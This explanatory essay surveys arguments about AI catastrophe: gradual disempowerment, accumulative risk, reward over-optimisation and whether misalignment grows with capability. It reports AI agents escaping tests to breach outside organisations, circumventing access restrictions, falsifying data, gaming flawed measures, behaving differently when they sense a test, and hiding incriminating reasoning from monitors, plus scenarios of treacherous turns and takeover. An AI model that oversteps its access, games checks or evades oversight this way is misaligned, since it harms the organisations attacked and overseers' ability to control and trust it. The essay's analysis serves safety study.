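In the United States, workers have received about 60 percent of national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of the economy. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved into other work. AI might be able to do that other work too. Companies that insisted on close human oversight would then lose business to those that didn't. People who expected machines to take over a profession would stop training for it, and the resulting shortage of skilled workers would speed up the change.

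Wages may give no early warning of this. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise as machines take over more tasks, then collapse before machines have taken over the last ones. For most of that process, automation would appear to benefit workers. The model, which is based on earlier simulations by economists, only illustrates what could happen.

For culture, they borrow the idea that beliefs and customs compete to spread, somewhat as organisms do. A belief that badly damages the community holding it tends to disappear along with the community. That limit would weaken if AI systems could keep a belief going on their own. Their small, early example is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile persona that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Conversations that users posted and newspaper articles about it ended up in the training data of later models.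 A short prompt can now bring out similar behaviour in models from other companies.

The argument about governments has the most historical support. Even a dictator needs police and soldiers, who can refuse orders or let a coup succeed. Governments that needed educated workers and willing soldiers had reason to build schools and extend political rights. Kulveit and colleagues contrast these governments with "rentier states", which get most of their income from sources such as oil. Rentier states need less from their citizens, so their citizens tend to have less say.

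Rentier states are suggestive evidence, but they don't all turn out alike. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil in the 1960s and has remained one, so strong institutions can evidently survive a large income that doesn't come from citizens' work. However, the Norwegian government still taxes its citizens and needs them as soldiers, teachers and officials, so even Norway doesn't show what happens when a state needs almost nothing from its people.

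If people lose control of the economy, culture or the state, they may find it harder to keep control of the other two, because each influences the others whether or not this benefits people. A government could try to correct for changes in the economy by taxing AI companies and giving the money to people who no longer earned wages, but Kulveit and colleagues reply that this would leave citizens dependent on a state that no longer depended on them. A company that had grown rich by replacing workers could also spend its money on lobbying and advertising against any limits.

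In the milder outcome, which they call relative disempowerment, people live comfortably but have less and less influence on what happens. In the worse one, absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and materials until some people can't meet basic needs. As in the imaginary organisation, no AI system has to seize power. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) similarly describes people losing control through "a series of small, apparently sensible decisions". It adds that once AI-run operations set the pace, everyone else needs more AI to keep up.

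### With or without a crash

Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, thinks a slow process could end in an obvious disaster. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes decisive from accumulative risk. A decisive catastrophe is a single abrupt event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system. An accumulative one begins with smaller harms, such as disinformation, surveillance, cyberattacks and lost jobs. These harms gradually weaken a society's ability to recover, until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse.

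Suppose a society can recover from any shock up to size 10, and shocks of size 6 happen about once a decade. If accumulating harms reduce its capacity to recover by 3 percent a year, then after 17 years it can no longer recover from a shock of size 6. People would probably blame the shock, even though earlier generations had survived several of the same size.

Some definitions exclude this kind of catastrophe. Kasirzadeh quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who reserves the term "existential catastrophe" for a single decisive event, rather than a combination of events that is bad in total. She also notes that researchers usually study social harms from AI separately from threats to humanity's survival. If her hypothesis is right, people who study discrimination or disinformation today may be studying the early stages of such a threat.

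Like the accumulation reply, her hypothesis depends on a threshold, and she leaves estimating it to other work. Societies also recover and adapt between shocks, so harms accumulate only if they arrive faster than people repair them. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) extends the idea to everyday conversations with chatbots, whose influence could build up through repetition and feedback. It presents its scenario as an illustration, not as evidence that this happens in every system.

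Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) describes a slow decline that could end suddenly. He thought the usual picture, of a powerful, malicious AI system taking its creators by surprise, was probably wrong. His first scenario starts from the fact that trial and error works better for goals people can measure quickly than for goals they can't. It is easier to find out what persuades a voter than what would help the voter choose well, and easier to reduce reported crimes than to prevent crime. AI would make people much better at pursuing the measurable goals, and the gap between those goals and what they really wanted would widen.

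At first, people would notice the problems and choose better measures. Eventually, Christiano suggested, the system would become too complicated to repair without AI that was itself pursuing measurable goals. The police might keep complaints down by hiding their failures. Investors' advisers might convince them that they were changing the world when they weren't. Countries that slowed down would fall behind, and many people would really be getting richer, so even well-informed observers would disagree about whether things were going badly. Christiano, who called this "going out with a whimper", doubted that there would be any definite moment when people agreed that things had gone wrong.

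In his second scenario, some AI systems seek influence for its own sake. As in Bostrom's treacherous turn, they behave well at first, which helps them gain influence. Society comes to depend on them until it could not recover if many automated systems failed at once. Then a war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack causes a few systems to stop cooperating, which makes the crisis worse and leads others to do the same. Christiano called this "going out with a bang". He also described a quieter version, in which military leaders give an order and nobody carries it out.

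In both Granovetter's crowd and Christiano's second scenario, each participant's behaviour depends on what the others have done, so little happens until most of the change comes at once. Christiano's scenario also requires AI systems that seek influence. He thought it very plausible that training would produce them by default, but he didn't claim to know how often it would.

### Who would lose power?

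The most detailed published criticism of Kulveit and colleagues is *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a set of rough notes on the Alignment Forum. It accepts that most people could lose influence gradually but doubts that everyone would. If machines do all the work and earn no wages, all income goes to the people who own capital. If AI systems do earn wages, competition may push those wages down to the cost of running the machines, and governments could tax them heavily.

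Even if this objection is right, most people's share of income could fall sharply. Suppose 100 people produce an income of 100. Wages make up 60 of that, shared equally, and capital earns the other 40. Ten people own 90 percent of the capital, so the other ninety receive 58 in total, 54 from wages and 4 from capital. If machines then replace all the workers and raise total income to 1,000, all of it goes to capital, and the ninety receive 100. Humans as a group still receive all the income, and the ninety are much richer than before, but their share has fallen from 58 percent to 10 percent.

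Those numbers give both sides some support. As the critic says, humanity has not lost economic control. But most people have lost most of their own economic control, as Kulveit and colleagues expect, even while getting richer. Rule by a few people would not count as a catastrophe under the definition used here, since some humans would still control the future, but many people would still worry about it.

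According to the same post, the leaders of a few powerful countries and companies probably wouldn't let themselves lose control, because they could ask truthful AI advisers what was happening and would be few enough to reach an agreement. It also argues that handing decisions to AI may not be bad, because a well-aligned AI system might represent people's interests better than they could themselves. Its guess is that a future in which everyone loses power despite well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

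That guess depends heavily on what "aligned" means. An AI system that does what its developer wants could still help one company outcompete another in ways that harm the public. A system that looks after humanity's long-term interests wouldn't, but that is a much higher standard. The argument about capital has a similar gap. Shares have value only while courts and governments enforce ownership, so owners keep their power only if the state continues to serve them. The critic's separate points about the economy and the state therefore depend on each other.

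Toward the end of the notes, the critic tries to build the strongest version of the argument they criticise, and finds it more convincing than expected. In this version, about twenty leading AI developers compete, along with hundreds of companies that adapt their models. Customers prefer AI systems that flatter them and bring quick advantages. People then adopt beliefs that justify what they are already doing, such as the idea that AI systems deserve to pursue projects of their own. Those who object lose ground because they use AI less. The decline doesn't need a power-hungry AI system, but it does need AI to remain somewhat misaligned for years. The critic doubts that it would, because people would put millions of capable AI systems to work on fixing the misalignment.

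A different criticism applies to both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) argues that gradual accounts assume that technology keeps advancing without interruption while people lose influence. This assumption may not hold, because chip factories, power stations and research laboratories depend on functioning societies. The disruption that Kasirzadeh describes might therefore slow or even stop AI progress, which could give people a chance to recover. Relative disempowerment, however, involves no such disruption, because the economy thrives throughout.

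Christiano's first scenario is harder to test than either. People already complain that institutions pursue measurable targets at the expense of real goals, and institutions already lobby, mislead and hide failures. Christiano acknowledged that, in the short term, the forces taking control away from humans would look much like ordinary corporate lobbying. This makes the scenario believable, but it also means that today's examples of bad targets would be just as common if people were going to keep correcting them.

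### Change that people welcome

A gradualist can accept all this and still point out that much of the cumulative change of the past few centuries went well. Around 1800, roughly four in ten children died before age five, and today fewer than one in twenty do. Most countries have abolished slavery and given women the vote. A society that had kept all its norms from 1700 would be worse by almost any standard people now hold.

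Later generations judge a social change by values that came from the change itself. If a society slowly came to approve of something terrible, its members would look back on the process as progress. Approval in hindsight is therefore weak evidence of progress where values have changed. Falling child mortality is better evidence, since parents in 1800 wanted their children to live as much as parents do now.

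Kulveit and colleagues could answer that these improvements happened while institutions needed healthy, educated and cooperative people. If that need explains most of the progress, the progress may not continue once the need is gone. But need can't explain all of it. Pensioners do no paid work, and democratic governments still spend a great deal on them, partly because they vote. Many campaigners against slavery had nothing to gain from abolition. The more past improvements came from votes and moral arguments, the better the chance that people could keep their influence after machines took over their jobs.

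## Does misalignment get worse as AI systems become more capable?

People can gradually lose control even if every AI system does what its user asks. The original accumulation reply describes a different danger, that misaligned systems will grow more powerful, so it matters whether AI becomes more or less misaligned as it improves. The evidence from 2026 seems mixed. OpenAI and Anthropic each described a new model as better aligned than its predecessors, but in the same year their models broke into the computer systems of real organisations.

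### Rate, opportunities and harm

Those facts are compatible, because the total harm from misaligned behaviour is the product of three quantities:

expected harm = share of tasks that go wrong × number of tasks × average harm per case

Suppose an AI system misbehaves in 1 of every 10,000 tasks, and people give it a million tasks a year, resulting in 100 incidents. Its successor misbehaves in only 1 of every 100,000 tasks, but it is so useful that people give it 100 million tasks a year. The number of incidents rises tenfold to 1,000, even though the rate of misbehavior has fallen tenfold. If the new system also has access to more valuable things, so that an average incident costs $1,000 instead of $100, the total annual cost rises from $10,000 to $1 million.

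The three quantities also affect one another. People give more work, and riskier work, to a system that rarely misbehaves, so a lower rate of misbehaviour can raise the other two. Anthropic's assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, which *Section 4a* summarises, called it the company's best-aligned model so far "by a significant margin", but also said that it probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any model Anthropic had released. Bad behaviour was rarer, but a more capable model can do more damage when it misbehaves.

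Greater capability could make misalignment more or less common. A more capable system is better at working out what people want, but it is also better at finding ways to score well without doing what they want. The average rate of misalignment is a poor guide to the risk of catastrophe, though, because a single case could be enough to cause one.

### Pushing too hard on a flawed measure

Developers usually can't directly measure what they want, so they rely on something easier to score. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for that model, describes a mild example. HealthBench, a test of medical answers, gives credit for each useful item, so a longer answer can score higher without being more useful. On the version for clinicians, OpenAI now subtracts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. This lowers the score of GPT-5.5, whose answers averaged about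 3,800 characters, from 57.2 to 51.8.

Optimizing a little for a flawed measure usually helps, because good answers tend to score well, but optimizing hard can reverse the effect. Suppose a developer generates several answers to a question and keeps the one with the highest score. The answers' real quality follows a bell curve, and almost every answer's score matches its quality. But one answer in 1,000 contains a trick that earns the top score, although its real quality is only average. The last column shows the real quality of the answer the developer keeps, in standard deviations above an average answer.

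| Answers to choose from | Chance that a trick wins | Average real quality of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 1.5 |
| 100 | 10% | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1.2 |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 0.0 |

Choosing from 100 answers instead of 10 improves the result, but choosing from 10,000 eliminates the whole benefit. The score rises with each row of the table, so a developer who watched only the score would see steady progress.

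Researchers call the harmful stage over-optimisation. Gao and colleagues measured it in language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They studied reward models, which developers use to train chatbots and which predict which of two answers a person will prefer. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used one "gold-standard" reward model in place of people. They trained other reward models on its choices and then optimised answers against these new models. The answers' gold-standard score rose at first and then fell.

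*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) gives the curve for reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for high scores:

true score = d × (α − β log d)

Here d measures how far training has moved the model from its starting point, and α and β are constants that depend on the reward model's size and data. The true score peaks where log d is α/β − 1 and falls back to its starting value where log d is α/β. So whatever the constants, a model has lost all its gains in true score once training has moved it about 2.7 times as far as the best point.

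The 2024 paper reports that the same formula fits training methods that use no separate reward model. Developers would like to know in advance where the peak lies, but *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues found no clear rule for how the peak's location depends on the amount of feedback.

In these experiments, researchers mostly vary how hard they train a model, not how capable it is. The 2024 paper found that smaller models relied more on simple features such as answer length, so more capable models may sometimes be less affected by a flawed measure.

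### Larger networks, worse results

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, varied the capability of AI agents in four simulations: road traffic, a city's response to COVID, insulin doses for a diabetic patient, and the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote nine flawed measures of success for these simulations and trained agents on each one, using neural networks that differed in size by a factor of 100 to 10,000. They then judged the agents by the true objective. In five of the nine cases, more capable agents did worse by that objective, and in four of those five the drop was abrupt.

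In one traffic case, the true objective included short journey times, but the agent was scored on average speed. Smaller networks let their cars join the main road, which slightly slowed the traffic already there. Larger networks stopped the cars before they could join, which can raise the average speed. Suppose that one car joining the road slows 19 others from 30 metres per second to 27 and then travels at 27 itself. The average speed is 27. If the car stops instead, the others stay at 30 and the average is 28.5, even though the stopped car never completes its journey.

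The measure and the true objective were positively correlated in most of the cases, often strongly, so a measure that usually tracks the objective can still fail when an agent optimizes it. But the most highly correlated pairs caused no trouble. Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad agents automatically by comparing them with a smaller agent that people had approved. Every detector did little better than chance, or worse, on at least one of five tasks.

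Two of the five cases depend on debatable objectives. The larger COVID networks imposed restrictions early and kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low. Pan and colleagues count this as misaligned because acting before the public can see the danger is politically damaging. The larger insulin networks reduced medical risk but cost more, which some patients would gladly accept. These agents also learned only from their scores, with no information about what their designers intended. Current language models often have that information, so the experiments show that capability can make a flawed measure more harmful, but not that it generally does.

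### How close is close enough?

Even if training never captures human values exactly, the gap might not matter. Grace points out that people's values differ, and that one person might reach different values depending on how a long period of reflection went. If an AI system's values fell within that range, a future it shaped should be no worse, on average, than one shaped by some other human. But nobody knows how small the gap would have to be for this to hold.

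Grace also suspects that the gap could be small. Yudkowsky had argued that human value is fragile. If a description of what people want left out boredom, the ideal future under that description might be one excellent moment repeated forever. Grace compares this with leaving the nose off a face. A child drawing from memory might forget the nose, but AI systems that learn from photographs almost never do. She expects learning from examples to produce many slight errors instead of one missing part.

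A short proof supports her. Suppose a person rates every possible future from 0 to 100, and an AI system's rating of each one is never more than 2 points off. The system can overrate the future it chooses by at most 2 points and underrate the person's favourite by at most 2, so its choice is at most 4 points worse than the best future available, however hard it optimises.

However, the proof requires the ratings to be close for every possible future, and people can check only a sample. A system could agree with people in 999 situations out of 1,000 and be badly wrong in the other one. As with the trick answers, a system that compares a few options will rarely come across the bad case, but one that searches through millions will tend to find it, because the option with the highest score is often the one with the largest error. Strong optimisation can therefore turn a small average difference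 in values into a large difference in results.

Grace's example of generated faces doesn't test this, because image generators are trained to produce typical faces. A closer comparison would be to search for the image that a face-recognition program scores highest as a face. This search can produce patterns that no person would call a face.

Grace also argues that future AI systems may not optimise so hard. A system that pushed one goal to the limit would cause trouble for its owner long before it caused a catastrophe, so buyers would often prefer a milder one. She accepts that her claim about small gaps does not cover a system that only pretends to share its developers' values, as in the treacherous turn, because such a system could have values of almost any kind.

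The remaining disagreement is partly about engineering. More capable systems can search further for high scores, but they can also help people check more of the unusual cases. Neither Grace nor her critics have measured which effect grows faster.

### Wrong goals or random mistakes?

Both sides of that argument assume that an AI system pursues something fairly consistently. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested whether models' failures look like that. They usually gave a model the same task at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

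error = bias² + variance

Bias is the consistent part of a model's error, such as choosing the same wrong answer every time. Variance is the part that changes from one attempt to the next. Error-incoherence is variance divided by total error. At 0, a model always fails in the same way, and at 1, its failures have no consistent direction.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on tasks that included science questions, programming and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned, or the more actions they took, the more incoherent their errors became. This is partly because harder questions take longer. But the pattern remained when the researchers compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question, even though the two groups were about equally accurate.

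Model size had a less consistent effect. On easy questions, the errors of larger Qwen3 models were more coherent than those of smaller ones. On the hardest questions, incoherence stayed level or rose with size, though the trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained networks to imitate a simple program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Larger networks reduced bias much faster than variance, which means they learned the correct target sooner than they learned to move towards it consistently.

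Hägele and colleagues conclude that the failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. This is somewhat reassuring about takeovers, since a long plan requires consistency. But incoherence here is the share of error that comes from variance, so it can rise even while both bias and variance fall. If bias² drops from 8 to 1 and variance from 2 to 1.5, the total error drops from 10 to 2.5, while incoherence rises from 20 to 60 percent. The improved model is more incoherent by this measure, but it is also more likely to complete a long plan.

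Different actions can also serve the same goal. It may be hard to predict which window a burglar will try each night, but he always wants to get in. Tests with a fixed right answer measure whether a model's answers are consistent, which is only indirect evidence about whether its aims are consistent.

Hägele and colleagues acknowledge a more serious limit. They believe training rewarded roughly what people wanted on their tasks. They worry that where training rewards the wrong thing, this mistake would come to dominate, because greater capability would remove the other kinds of error but not that one.

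### What developers measured in 2026

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says GPT-6 Astra is better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The system card gives the results behind this claim. The last row comes from Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception.

| How often the model misbehaved | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Serious flags in simulated coding work for OpenAI staff | 0.135% | 0.063% |
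| Unwanted outcomes in simulated office work | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Trying to get around a warning or access restriction | 64% | 19% |
| Attacking a planted off-limits target during very hard security tasks | 55.4% | 0% |
| Falsifying data in a simulated research task | 36% | 0.17% |

Some of this is good evidence of improvement. OpenAI wrote the test of warnings after Astra's training had finished, so Astra could not have been trained on it. The office results measure what the model did, such as whether it made an unauthorised purchase, and not how it described its intentions. The difference is smaller in normal use, because OpenAI by default tells its models when to ask for approval. With those instructions, the office figures were 8.0 percent for Sol and 3.0 percent for Astra.

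The coding flags show how the three quantities interact. A serious flag means the model did something a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking. Across the same 54,218 tasks, Sol received 73 serious flags and Astra received 34. That difference is too large to be chance, but at these rates Astra would receive more serious flags in total if people gave it a little more than twice as much work as Sol.

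A fall in flags may also overstate the improvement. OpenAI identifies misaligned coding behaviour partly by having one model read another's written reasoning, and it acknowledges that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information there. If Astra's reasoning reveals less, some misbehaviour could go unflagged. Flags for searching for passwords and other credentials rose, although flags generally fell.

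Models that recognise a test may also behave better than usual. In the coding simulation, Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6 percent of cases, compared with 2.8 percent for Sol. When OpenAI excluded the tasks where either model showed such signs, Astra still had about 57 percent fewer serious flags than Sol. But this method misses any suspicions that a model doesn't write down. Apollo Research saw such signs in 41 to 51 percent of its samples, depending on how long Astra reasoned, and concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment.

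Anthropic's reports on its own models show no clear trend in the rate of misbehaviour. Anthropic described Claude Opus 4.5 as broadly well aligned, and reported a similarly low overall rate of misbehaviour for Opus 4.6, though some kinds increased. Anthropic's *System Card* (July 2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports no new concerning alignment properties. Here too, the models' awareness of tests probably lowers the figures somewhat. Zvi's *Claude Opus 4.6* reports that some kinds of misbehaviour increased modestly when Anthropic suppressed the model's internal signs that it was being tested.

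Anthropic's estimates of risk have nevertheless risen slightly. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 rates the alignment risk as very low, but higher than for earlier Sonnet models. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, the AI newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz quotes a similar judgement about that model and argues that alignment techniques are improving more slowly than capabilities. He adds that the absence of a disaster so far is only modest evidence that the risk is low. His argument fits Anthropic's reports, but they give no common scale for comparing how fast alignment and capabilities are improving.

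### Incidents and outside tests

In July 2026, the model-sharing website Hugging Face disclosed that autonomous AI agents had breached its systems. OpenAI later confirmed that the agents had escaped from one of its internal security tests, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). OpenAI writes in Astra's system card that difficult problems from ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks, were central to the incident. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks afterwards.

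The system card attributes misaligned behaviour in coding work mostly to agents being too eager to finish the task and reading instructions too permissively, and it mentions the breach as a more severe case. On that description, the breach looks more like over-optimisation than a bid for power or random mistakes. It harmed a real company because the agents were capable enough to reach it.

Anthropic later disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations during its own tests, after someone misconfigured a testing environment. In September, Australia's prime minister confirmed that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government website for health statistics and accessed non-public files.

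The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had its own incident in July. It ran seven models a total of 122 times to compare a new simulated network with an existing one. Axios reports that Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 actions to try to compromise real people or organisations, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. AISI's researchers traced all 19 actions to "a few connected behaviors", so they shouldn't count as 19 separate failures. According to OpenAI, the instructions listed the systems the models could attack but did not explain how they could use the open internet. AISI considers this omission a possible cause. The programmer Simon Willison found the result unsurprising because AISI had given the models internet access and switched off some of their safeguards.

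These incidents show that current models can cause unauthorised breaches, but a list of incidents can't show whether the rate is changing. Nobody has a comparable count for earlier years or knows how many similar tests ended without trouble. Companies may also have looked harder for incidents after the first disclosure.

AISI's simulations are more useful for this question because different models faced the same situation. The models had to solve a hard security problem and could reach simulated targets outside the permitted area. Help Net Security reports that GPT-6 Astra completed an attack on those targets in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5. AISI had switched off safeguards meant to block such attacks.

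These percentages seem to be evidence that misalignment rises with capability, but they count only completed attacks, which take skill as well as willingness. A weaker model that tried and failed would not be counted. AISI also found that Astra engaged in unauthorised attack activity more often than the other two, which suggests that skill doesn't fully explain the difference. Astra sometimes detected that its surroundings were simulated, and AISI doesn't know how much this influenced its behaviour.

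Most of Astra's attacks on outside targets seem to have depended on unclear limits in the instructions. In AISI's testing, which the system card reports separately, Astra attacked such targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Astra also often asked for permission, which the older models never did, but it sometimes took an automated reply as approval even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

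OpenAI's planted target and AISI's simulation rank the two models in opposite orders, though both tests offered a forbidden shortcut during a hard security task. OpenAI designed its test after the Hugging Face breach and says that training had penalised cheating on other tasks. Astra may have learned to avoid shortcuts like the planted one without learning to avoid all of them. If so, a model's alignment can be uneven, just as its capabilities can, and the question of which model is more aligned may have no single answer either.

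A third comparison shows no clear relationship between capability and cheating. The Decoder reports how often five models tried to cheat in AISI's security tests. Among OpenAI's models, the rate fell from 14.1 percent of runs with GPT-5.4 to 11.4 percent with its successor, GPT-5.5, then rose to 12.6 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol. Among Anthropic's, it was 9.1 percent for Opus 4.7 and 7.8 percent for the more capable Mythos Preview. GPT-5.4 had 475 runs, and if the other models had similar numbers, most of the differences between models from the same company could be due to chance.

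### Which way the total is moving

The clearest change is in how much harm a single case of misalignment could do. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes results that AISI reported in December 2026 from a simulated company network with strong defences. GPT-5.6 Sol failed to take control of the network in every run, while GPT-6 Astra and a newer version, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in every run they completed. The typical run cost $429 with Astra and $168 with the newer version. The results show a large increase in ability between two models, even though the rate of serious coding flags fell by half from one to the other. They don't show that the models could break into any well-defended company, because the network had no human defenders and a configuration mistake gave the models an easier start than AISI intended.

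There is much less evidence about the rate itself. On routine work, it suggests the rate fell between OpenAI's two most closely compared models. On difficult security tasks, the results depend on the test and on how clearly the rules are written. Nearly all the comparisons cover models released within about a year of each other, and in many of them developers tested their own models. To establish a trend, an independent group would need to give several generations of models the same tests, make those tests hard to distinguish from real work, and judge the models by their actions.

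A falling rate would not by itself show that the gradualist is right, because total harm also depends on the number of tasks and the average harm per case. If the number of tasks rises tenfold and the average harm per case triples, the rate must fall to a thirtieth of its old value just to keep total harm level. Between Sol and Astra, the rate of serious coding flags fell to a little under half its old value. The number of tasks has surely grown, but developers don't publish it in a form that anyone could multiply by these rates.

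## Does gradual progress leave time to correct mistakes?

To reduce the rate of misbehaviour, developers have to find out why one model went wrong and fix it before a more capable model makes a worse mistake. Many gradualists expect gradual progress to give developers time to do this. LeCun relied on that expectation when he described engineers adding guardrails as AI advances beyond the level of a cat, and OpenAI has made a similar idea its policy.

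### Learning from each model

OpenAI once expected artificial general intelligence (AGI) to arrive at a single discontinuous moment, when AI systems would go from solving toy problems to changing the world. In 2025 the company said it had changed its mind. Its *How we think about safety and alignment* describes the first AGI as "just one point along a series of systems of increasing usefulness".

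The two views call for different kinds of caution. If a great jump lies ahead, developers can't learn much from today's systems about what comes after it. The best they can do is practice by treating weak systems as if they were dangerous, as OpenAI did in 2019 when it initially held back its language model GPT-2 for fear of misuse. If there is no jump, the next system will resemble the current one, and developers can learn how to make it safe by watching what goes wrong when people use the current one. OpenAI calls this iterative deployment and says it also gives society time to adapt.

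The company qualified its position, calling lessons from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for later ones. It also hopes to use AI to align superintelligence, but concedes that nobody has proved this will work.

The philosopher William MacAskill relies more heavily on that hope. *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?* quotes his argument that people won't have to align a strong superintelligence unaided. They would first align a system slightly short of AGI, then work with that system to align the next one, and so on. He grants that going from AI that can automate AI research to superintelligence might take only months. But if a million copies of a trustworthy system each did as much work as one researcher, they would do more than 80,000 years of research in a month.

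This plan works only if abilities arrive in the right order. MIRI's *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"* points out that AI would have to become capable of solving alignment before it became capable of causing a catastrophe, and that nobody knows where either level lies. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares work. The response has one author, who doesn't claim to speak for the whole institute.)

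There is some reason to worry about the order. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), acknowledges that current training methods generally improve abilities faster when success is easy to measure. It is much easier to check whether a program runs faster than whether an alignment method will work on a system nobody has built yet. If the million copies weren't trustworthy, people couldn't rely on any of their 80,000 years of research.

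The MIRI response also suggests that OpenAI may be using "continuous" to mean "slow". OpenAI expects AI to change the world more than the past five centuries have, which the response interprets as centuries of change within a few years. This interpretation is a little unfair, because OpenAI wrote only that the transformation would start within a few years. But fast progress still limits how much developers can learn. Suppose they need a year to understand a failure, find a fix and test it. If the length of the tasks that models can complete doubles every four months, a fix designed for a model that can do a day's work will be applied to one that can do eight days' work.

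### Access that nobody granted

In *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further than OpenAI and argue that no capability threshold will have sudden effects on the world, partly because technology spreads slowly and capability isn't the same as power.

Electricity, computers and the internet each took decades to change the economy. Companies had to invent useful products, train workers and reorganise themselves, and governments had to adapt their laws. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the same of AI. They therefore predicted that a company's announcement of AGI would give businesses and policymakers no reason to act.

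In September 2026, OpenAI said that GPT-6 Astra probably marked the onset of AGI, and its president, Greg Brockman, ended a press briefing with the words "Welcome to the AGI era" (Franzen, 2026). But OpenAI had already tightened its controls on Astra nearly a month earlier, because it had concluded on 7 August that the model might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability defined in its own safety rules. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company then began using software tools to monitor all internal use of Astra.

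So Narayanan and Kapoor seem to have been right about the label "AGI", but a threshold for one specific capability did give OpenAI a reason to act. The two researchers could reply that OpenAI chose where to put that threshold, much as a town chooses a speed limit.

Slow adoption is also poor protection against harm that starts inside an AI company. The agents that breached Hugging Face in July came from an internal test, so it made no difference how long banks and hospitals take to adopt new software. As one exception to their own view, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI might speed up AI research enough to cause some sudden effects, and they recommend early warning systems for this. In November, InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra was the first public model that OpenAI had rated "high" on this risk.

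Their other argument is that a system's power depends on the access it has, and that people can choose to keep AI as a tool under human oversight however capable it becomes. They expect businesses to want that oversight anyway, with regulation to reinforce it where necessary.

In some of the 2026 cases, people gave AI systems access by accident. OpenAI disclosed in August that a badly configured test environment at an outside evaluator had let models reach the public internet. In September, a research model at OpenAI used a configuration error to get limited internet access.

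In other cases, agents gained access on their own. According to OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face breach, the agents exploited vulnerabilities in shared infrastructure, gained internet access and then entered other organisations' systems. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that, in an incident involving the US Department of Education, agents found developer keys that let them use a government data service, although they gathered only public information. OpenAI later told teams of agents to try to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws, moved between systems and reached the live internet, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

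These cases show that capability and power aren't independent when the capability is hacking, because hacking is largely the skill of gaining unauthorized access. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that people built the weak barriers and could build better ones, and OpenAI did cut off internet access before it resumed training. But with this approach, people keep control only as long as they fix security holes faster than AI systems find them.

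They also have to want to keep the holes closed, but an AI system is often worth paying for because of the access it has. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, Zvi Mowshowitz expects, as Kulveit and colleagues do, that competition will push companies into removing human oversight.

### Before and after

Yudkowsky and Soares's case doesn't depend on a jump or a threshold. They make their main argument against learning by steps in "A Closer Look at Before and After", which a commenter reproduces under the post *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*. "Before" is the period when AI systems can neither kill everyone nor stop people from changing the systems' goals, and "After" is the period when they can. Developers can safely run tests only Before, but alignment has to hold After. No safe test can reproduce the situation After, when an AI system really has the option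 of taking over and knows it. The first complete test of an alignment method therefore happens when a failure could not be corrected.

Their example is a co-worker called Bob, whom you are thinking of making dictator of your country. You could first make him mock dictator of your town and see whether he abuses his position. But the townspeople are watching him and can still beat him up or deny him the job, so even if he behaves well, you learn little about what he would do with an army.

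Developers could instead try to fool an AI system into believing that it had a chance to take over. To know whether the trick had worked, they would need a reliable theory of how the system thinks that stayed true as the system became more intelligent. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with designing a space probe, which engineers also can't fully test in the conditions that matter. Engineers sometimes succeed at the first attempt, but only with strong theories, which AI researchers don't have.

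This argument doesn't require large steps, since the last system Before and the first system After could be almost identical, but it does require that the difference between the two periods matters. One commenter objects that a machine built in America usually works in Australia. Another replies that this change is different because it gives the system a reason to turn against people that it mostly lacked before, though that is a good reply only if the system wants power.

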